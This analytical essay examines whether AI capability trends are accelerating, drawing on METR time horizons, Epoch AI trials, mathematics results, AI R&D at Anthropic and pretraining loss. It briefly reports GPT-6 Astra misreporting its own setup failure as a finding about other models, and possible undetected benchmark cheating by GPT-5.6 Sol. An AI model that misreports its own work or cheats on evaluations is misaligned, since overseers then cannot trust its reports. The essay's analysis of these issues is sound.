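Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several of four measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Lewis notes that both the index and METR's horizons show it. Errors in METR's human times cannot explain the acceleration of the index, so the agreement is good evidence against faulty human times as the cause. It is not good evidence against benchmark targeting, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI warns that progress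 may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How large an error would restore the old slope

Most of the issues critics raise about the human completion times, such as hourly pay, unfamiliar code and the choice of average, mainly affect the level of the time-horizon trend. Errors that are larger for newer models also change its slope, and METR's corrections for Claude Opus 4.6 indicate by how much.

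The doubling times in the table cover the 35 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 and assume that GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is correct. Because they are based on only two models, they are a rough guide to each correction's effect rather than a new estimate of the trend.

| Assumption about Claude Opus 4.6 | Its horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | 4.6 months |
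| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours | 4.7 months |
| Correction for errors in human times | about 8.4 hours | 4.9 months |
| Largest reduction from another curve | about 7.8 hours | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| Largest correction for errors in human times | about 4.8 hours | 5.5 months |
| Lower end of METR's 95% interval | 5.3 hours | 5.4 months |
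| Upper end of METR's 95% interval | 66 hours | 3.5 months |

None of these brings the doubling time back to seven months. That would require Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon to be under two hours, about a sixth of METR's estimate. Small differences between recent doubling times mean little because, by the same calculation, METR's interval for this model alone allows doubling times from 3.5 to 5.4 months.

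A sixfold error would therefore probably have to come from the models' results themselves, for example from training aimed at similar tasks or from cheating that reviewers missed, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Statistical re-analysis is poorly suited to finding such errors because METR's data don't distinguish passes that depend on narrow practice from those that reflect general ability. Fitting a new curve or using better human times still counts both as successes.

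## Comparisons with real work and new discoveries

If models have become better at programming or research in general, they should also be better at work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Researchers have looked for this improvement in office tasks, expert judgement, software projects and open problems in mathematics.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

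Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI scored the results against a list of requirements that a person's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% means it could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

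The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

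Models can meet 65% of requirements on average and still complete almost no tasks in full. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one with a probability of 65%, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it needs a probability of 93% for each. The average can therefore rise for years while hardly any of the work is good enough to hand over, and then much of it can become good enough within a short time. Some requirements are also harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones.

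The choice of tasks makes a poor result more likely. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the organization's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes the tasks that models master, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated.

Benchmarks have a related bias. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. Scores on such tasks should rise quickly, even if models are improving slowly at most other work.

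### Work that only people can grade

METR's November 2026 update included two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's research, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving at designing tests, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can be above the bar and still not be good enough for METR's staff to use. The labels also have no units, so nobody can compare the improvement with a doubling time.

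Faisal adds that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Each result takes an expert's time, while a computer can grade thousands of programs with little human effort.

OpenAI found that its agents do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

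METR's chart would predict that a model with a time horizon of one working week (40 hours) and a β of 0.6 completes about 90% of three-hour tasks, far more than the actual 46%. But METR's human times are for outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own researchers, a three-hour task might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. The predicted success rate would then be between 44% and 70%, which includes the actual rate. Much of the gap may therefore come from different ways of measuring task length, which is an error of level.

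Faisal also cites a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because METR's 80% horizons are much less certain than its 50% horizons.

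Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June, which would mean the forecasts have the wrong slope. However, METR's trend, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, rises only about 2.6-fold in five months, so the gap could have tripled against it only if models had made no progress on real work at all.

That conflicts with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the conflict. When agents improve, employees give them harder work, so the success rate can stay flat or fall while the agents' ability rises.

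### Patches that pass the tests

Software offers a more controlled comparison, because people can review the same patches that automated tests have graded. In August 2025, METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's patches passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR found none that was ready to merge into the project without changes. Common faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting.

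METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure because maintainers also reject some human-written patches that their projects once accepted.

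In the study, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and it rose by about 10 points a year less. This suggests that the benchmark overstated both how many patches were usable and how fast that share was growing, though METR considered the evidence on growth only suggestive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they could not revise rejected patches after reading the reviewer's comments, as human developers can.

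### Whether people work faster with AI

In METR's best-known test of real work, from early 2025, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This result is now out of date. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up meaningfully, but it also found that its method no longer worked well. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.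 Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task harder to interpret.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

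This is good evidence that the newer model's advantage is useful to people as well as visible in benchmark scores. However, it covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure. It also compares only two models, so it does not show how much faster a person works with either model than alone.

### Problems without a known answer

An open problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

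*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025, and almost 70 times the average rate for that period. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the suspicion that AI finds counterexamples by brute force, which might seem plausible because a single case can refute a general claim.

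The largest single set of results came from OpenAI in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers in the set, covering 372 problems. OpenAI reported full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

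OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results for about 9% of them, and full solutions for about 6%. It had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The success rate depends on which problems a company counts, so selective reporting can distort it even when every proof is correct.

Even when a problem has no existing answer that could leak, a model may have help from unpublished or unfinished human work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, writes that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and two other mathematicians who had been working on the problem disagree about what happened. Completing the proof was still a real achievement, and mathematicians also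 build on each other's methods.

These results are the best evidence that high scores in mathematics reflect real ability. They are much weaker evidence of how fast that ability is growing. Models that improve steadily may solve no famous problems for years and then many at once when they become good enough. The number solved also depends on how many problems developers try and how much they spend, and its growth has to slow as the unsolved problems run out.

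### Solutions and understanding

Some mathematicians object to treating famous problems as a benchmark at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that the real goal is understanding, that solutions are only a proxy for it, and that AI companies' push to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

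The argument follows the logic of Goodhart's law. As long as people had to find the proofs, a solution to a famous problem almost always meant somebody had understood something new. AI can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding. In mid-September, Aaronson thought probably no human had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution.

In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a reason for more optimism: once mathematicians understand the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they will be able to use them in other work, some of it practical. Understanding may therefore come after the proofs, though people would have to work at it or leave that to AI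 too.

The medallists' objection concerns what the results are good for, not the correctness of the proofs or the models' ability to find them. A chart of solved problems can accurately track how well models prove theorems and still mislead readers about progress in mathematics.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

AI research is another activity with no answer key. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution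 to the research probably caused most of this acceleration.

The main published evidence depends more on benchmarks than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that METR measured the pace with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the doubling in pace is a change in the slope of a benchmark trend. If Anthropic had trained its models more heavily for benchmark-like tasks after October 2025, that training would have distorted the trend and produced part of the acceleration.

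METR saw other evidence that might rule this out, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the question either.

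The estimated acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Outsiders who plot only released models may therefore miss part of a real acceleration.

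Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. In Cotra's model, capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up:

progress = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

If computing power and efficiency each normally contribute one unit a year, then doubling the total from two units to four while computing power grows as before requires efficiency to contribute three units instead of one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

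Finding more efficient algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so making output grow two to three times faster requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

This roughly matches Anthropic staff's informal reports of a 12-fold speed-up, but such reports are weak evidence. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought they were faster when they were slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

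Counting output is no more reliable. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

### Why checkable work moves faster

How developers train models partly explains both the failures in office work and the successes in mathematics. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt, and a computer can easily grade a proof or a program. Grading a research plan takes an expert, and the plan's value may not be clear for months.

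The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not appear on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that set-up. Epoch AI cautions that an acceleration is hard to detect on this measure because it had only about a year of earlier data.

Checking also helps after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

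1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. A proof checker can pick out the correct attempt, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still be very useful.

Without a reliable checker, most of this advantage disappears. About three of the 300 attempts are good. Suppose a reviewer accepts all of those but also 10% of the bad ones, or about 30. Only about one in eleven accepted attempts is good, and someone still has to read all 300.

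The same success rate can therefore be valuable in mathematics and useless in an office. OpenAI could publish results for 9% of its 4,000 problems and set the rest aside, but an employer who received good work on 9% of assignments would have to check them all. Software patches are in between, because tests can check whether a program works but not whether its maintainers will want to keep the code.

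Research at an AI company includes both checkable work and work that is hard to check. OpenAI says its agents carry out well-defined research tasks, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Suppose checkable work takes up 80% of a researcher's time and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the checkable part took no time, the whole job would be only five times as fast.

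A tenfold speed-up like the one Cotra infers is therefore possible only if judgement is less than a tenth of the work or AI speeds up the judgement too. If neither is true, the acceleration at Anthropic has other causes as well, or the index overstates it.

Some results do not fit the division between checkable work and judgement. OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex inference programming, although a computer can test much of that work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rise and the better ratings for test design suggest that progress on judgement may be delayed rather than absent.

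To show whether the gap is widening, a comparison of model generations would need to use the same reviewers throughout, without telling them which model did the work. It would also need to keep the tasks that models learn to do, such as the chart-making task that Epoch AI removed, because those successes are part of the trend.

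## Whether the upward curves can continue

How long a curve can rise depends partly on its scale. A percentage score has to stop at 100, or sooner if some tasks are impossible. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon have no maximum. If a system could complete any task that a person can, however long, its time horizon would be infinite.

These curves depend on companies' spending on chips and electricity, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. A forecaster therefore needs to know only whether the growth will last long enough for models to do work that now takes people months or years.

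METR's time horizon may stop being a meaningful measure before it stops growing. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so it would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as separate one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task. Cotra points out that long projects are usually easier to divide than short ones. Two people can't easily share an hour of debugging, but a team can work in parallel on a program that would take one person a month. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra expects dividing projects this way to work only in part, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

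### Exponential growth and S-curves

Growth that looks exponential is often the early part of an S-curve, which levels off later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of forecasts that assume such growth will continue, gives the example of a "trillion pound baby". A baby that weighs 7.5 pounds at birth and doubles its weight in five months would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its fifteenth birthday if it kept doubling at that pace.

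The comparison to a baby is a fair warning, but a baby's growth slows almost at once. By its first birthday, a baby has usually tripled its birth weight, whereas doubling at its early pace would have multiplied it by five. Time horizons have doubled about 16 times, from the two seconds that Understanding AI gives for GPT-2 to about 40 hours, and the recent doublings came faster than the early ones. People also know from experience how large a baby can get, but they have no earlier AI industry from which to judge how far these trends can go.

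METR fitted several curves to data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected a logistic S-curve because the data showed no sign of slowing. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

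The formula for a logistic curve makes this concrete:

h(t) = M / (1 + (M/h₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

Here h₀ is today's horizon, M is the ceiling, t is the time from now and T is the doubling time while the horizon is far below the ceiling. The table assumes that h₀ is 40 hours and T is 3.6 months.

| Ceiling on the horizon | Doubling time today | Horizon in 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | about 1,880 hours |
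| 10,000 hours | 3.6 months | about 1,590 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 3.8 months | about 660 hours |
| 200 hours | 4.5 months | about 180 hours |

METR's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 alone allows doubling times from 3.5 to 5.4 months, so nobody could tell these four curves apart today. Yet their predictions for 20 months ahead differ by a factor of ten. On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens by only a quarter by the time the horizon reaches a fifth of the ceiling. The absence of a slowdown is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but very little evidence for or against one at 1,000 hours.

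The same data cannot rule out faster growth either. METR's comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration, and Moss later found that four trends fitted about equally well.

### How often an agent fails

To say anything about a ceiling, one needs an idea of why agents fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one: an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length t is:

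p = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is therefore h × ln p / ln 0.5. For 80%, this gives 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ratio is about a quarter, which is close given the noise in the data.

Later evidence counts against a strictly constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, in which the exponent becomes (t/h)^K, and found K below 1 for every model, which means an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it gets further into a task. Ord accepted the correction. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, with K = 0.6, which is typical of the AI agents, and β = 0.6 for METR's curve.

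| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but not by enough to show which is right. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to work that requires 99% reliability, for which estimates of the horizon range from 2 to 35 minutes. People have a K of about 0.4, so a person with the same 40-hour horizon as the agent with a K of 0.6 would complete about 30% of the 160-hour tasks, compared with about 20% for the agent.

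In all three versions, a horizon that doubles at every level of reliability means the agent makes mistakes half as often. The halving could continue for a long time without any breakthrough. If developers fix the most common failures first, and each generation of models removes the same share of those that remain, the horizon grows exponentially.

The growth would stop if developers could not eliminate some causes of failure. If they eliminated every cause except one that ruins an agent's work at a constant rate, once every 1,440 hours on average, the horizon could never exceed about 1,000 hours. If the other failures halved every 3.6 months, the horizon would follow exactly the S-curve in the third row of the earlier table. Such a ceiling would depend mainly on how well agents notice and correct their mistakes, because a mistake corrected in time does not end the task.

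### Faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project thinks the horizon will probably grow faster than exponentially. An AI able to do every human task would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If developers ever build such an AI, growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point.

Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes T months, all the doublings after today together take:

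T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

If T is 3.6 months and d is 0.92, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months. It would take 24 months if d were 0.85, and it would never happen if d were 1. The project's model is more complicated but just as sensitive to d. In one version, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

The argument depends on what makes long tasks hard for AI. One of METR's shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30. The longer task has more steps, and they are also harder. AI agents may eventually become able to do every step. But if each step carries even a tiny risk of a mistake that the agent cannot undo, its chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. Its horizon would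 then stay finite, as a person's would.

So d could be below 1 while agents master the hard steps, then rise to 1 or higher once accumulated mistakes become the main problem. Past doubling times do not show when that would happen.

### From a working week to a working year

This extrapolation starts from Faisal's figure of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at the recent and the original doubling times. The second row assumes that gaming and other errors make today's horizon look four times as long as it is.

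| True horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10 hours | 28 months | 54 months |

Counting from November 2026, the first row gives a date of summer 2028 or early 2030, depending on the doubling time. Correcting for the fourfold exaggeration adds 7 to 14 months, while the choice of doubling time changes the date by 19 months or more. These dates all assume a 50% success rate. On METR's curve, reaching 80% would take another 2.3 doublings, or about 8 to 16 months.

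METR would have great difficulty checking such a forecast. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a year, and at the recent pace the models' horizon would grow tenfold in that time. METR already relies on estimates for most of its long tasks, so a 2,000-hour horizon would depend largely on guesses about how long such projects take. The measured trend could become meaningless even if it never slowed.

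### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good test because they included numbers and a deadline. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's chart, at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the result would be between 15 and 40 hours.

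In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In March, Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November, METR estimated a working week for GPT-6 Astra. That is at the upper end of Cotra's January range but less than half of the March guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows how much a single noisy measurement can change a careful forecaster's prediction.

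Projections from the older trend have also been too low. Understanding AI used a doubling time of six or seven months and projected month-long tasks in 2028. At that pace, task lengths would have grown from GPT-5's horizon of about three hours in August 2025 to a week in the second half of 2027, roughly a year later than they did.

Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The record that August was about 75%, and six months later it was still below 85%. The benchmark's flawed tasks might have kept scores below 85% even if models had become as good at programming as they were in the scenario, but they do not explain the ten-point gap in August.

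The scenario also forecast longer time horizons than were observed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. For the extrapolation of METR's chart, the figures were 33 and 41. Any difference in how the companies measure task length affects both forecasts equally, so the scenario's horizons were about three times as long as the extrapolation's, or about six months ahead at the recent pace.

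### Gains that developers can make only once

Part of the recent acceleration may come from a change that developers cannot repeat. For most of the history of language models, developers devoted nearly all their training compute to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Around 2024 they began to use much more of it for reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without increasing its total compute, but a developer already using 50% can at most double it.

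*METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses this argument to predict that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gain from the faster growth would remain after the slowdown, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar argument but estimates the whole benefit at less than a year of ordinary progress.

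Early in 2026, some evidence supported a slowdown. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons had risen quickly with the first reasoning models, then slowed to their earlier growth rate after o3. The 50% horizons kept rising fast, but METR's software was making its curves too flat at the time, which could account for part of the difference. By November the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared, though the forecast allows until 2027.

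The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at each company separately and found a pattern that fits a one-time gain. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of reinforcement learning, arriving later, rather than a result of AI speeding up the company's research.

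If this explanation is right, the curve will not keep getting steeper, but the present slope may or may not last. Both companies improved at a steady pace after they accelerated. It is also hard to be sure that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI notes that in the same few months, developers began to let models reason at length and to spend more computing power on each answer.

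### Computing power and better algorithms

The supply of computing power is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and it expects that growth to slow too. *METR Time Horizons* argues that after 2030, further growth at the historical rate would cost trillions of dollars.

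Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of how long the compute needed takes to halve: six, seven and a half, and eight months. These imply efficiency gains of about three- to fourfold a year.

Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute grows about tenfold. If companies stopped adding hardware, only the efficiency gain would remain. Since log 3 is about half of log 10, growth on a logarithmic chart would slow by about half, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 7.5 months. This is a rough estimate, and the true slowdown could be larger because researchers need computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

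Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known case of a trend that was also a target. Chip makers planned their work around this rate, and it held for decades. They could meet the target only by fitting more transistors on each chip, so the count stayed accurate. But from the mid-2000s, the speed of a single processor core rose much more slowly than the number of transistors. A trend can continue for years after it has stopped tracking what people care about. Time horizons are more vulnerable than transistor counts, because developers can also raise them by training models narrowly on tasks like those in the test.

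### AI that speeds up AI research

Limited hardware would matter less if AI made researchers much more productive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three stages:

1. More capable models do more research work.
2. More research work leads to more research progress, even if computing power stays the same.
3. More research progress leads to more capable models.

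Davidson considers the evidence for the first stage much stronger after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but the evidence for the second stage has changed less. A doubling of the pace without a matching increase in computing power contradicts economists who expected an early bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still come later. Some new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which would again make progress depend on hardware.

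The feedback grows without limit only if it is strong enough. Suppose an improvement of one unit leads, through the three stages, to r further units, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is two units, so the rate of progress doubles once and then holds steady. If r is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last and the total has no limit. A twofold acceleration like the one METR estimated could therefore come from a loop that is far too weak to sustain itself.

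Researchers following the same events disagree widely. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a runaway loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

All the forecasts above start from benchmark results. In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of record, which is harder to inflate by training for particular tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict it.

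The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in a text gives:

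log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

In this formula, N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table gives figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the geometric mean of the probabilities calculated from them.

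| | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

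This acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. The new slope also cannot last long. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in under five years, and the model would then predict every token of the code with certainty. Programmers make many arbitrary choices, such as variable names, so the real minimum is above zero and the line has to flatten sooner.

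### How far to trust the acceleration

Several features of the data could exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method produced 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. This would hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the line before 2026 look too flat. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it used little text.

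Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them predict code in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. OpenAI's models may differ, but a change in the training mix seems unlikely to account for most of a sevenfold acceleration.

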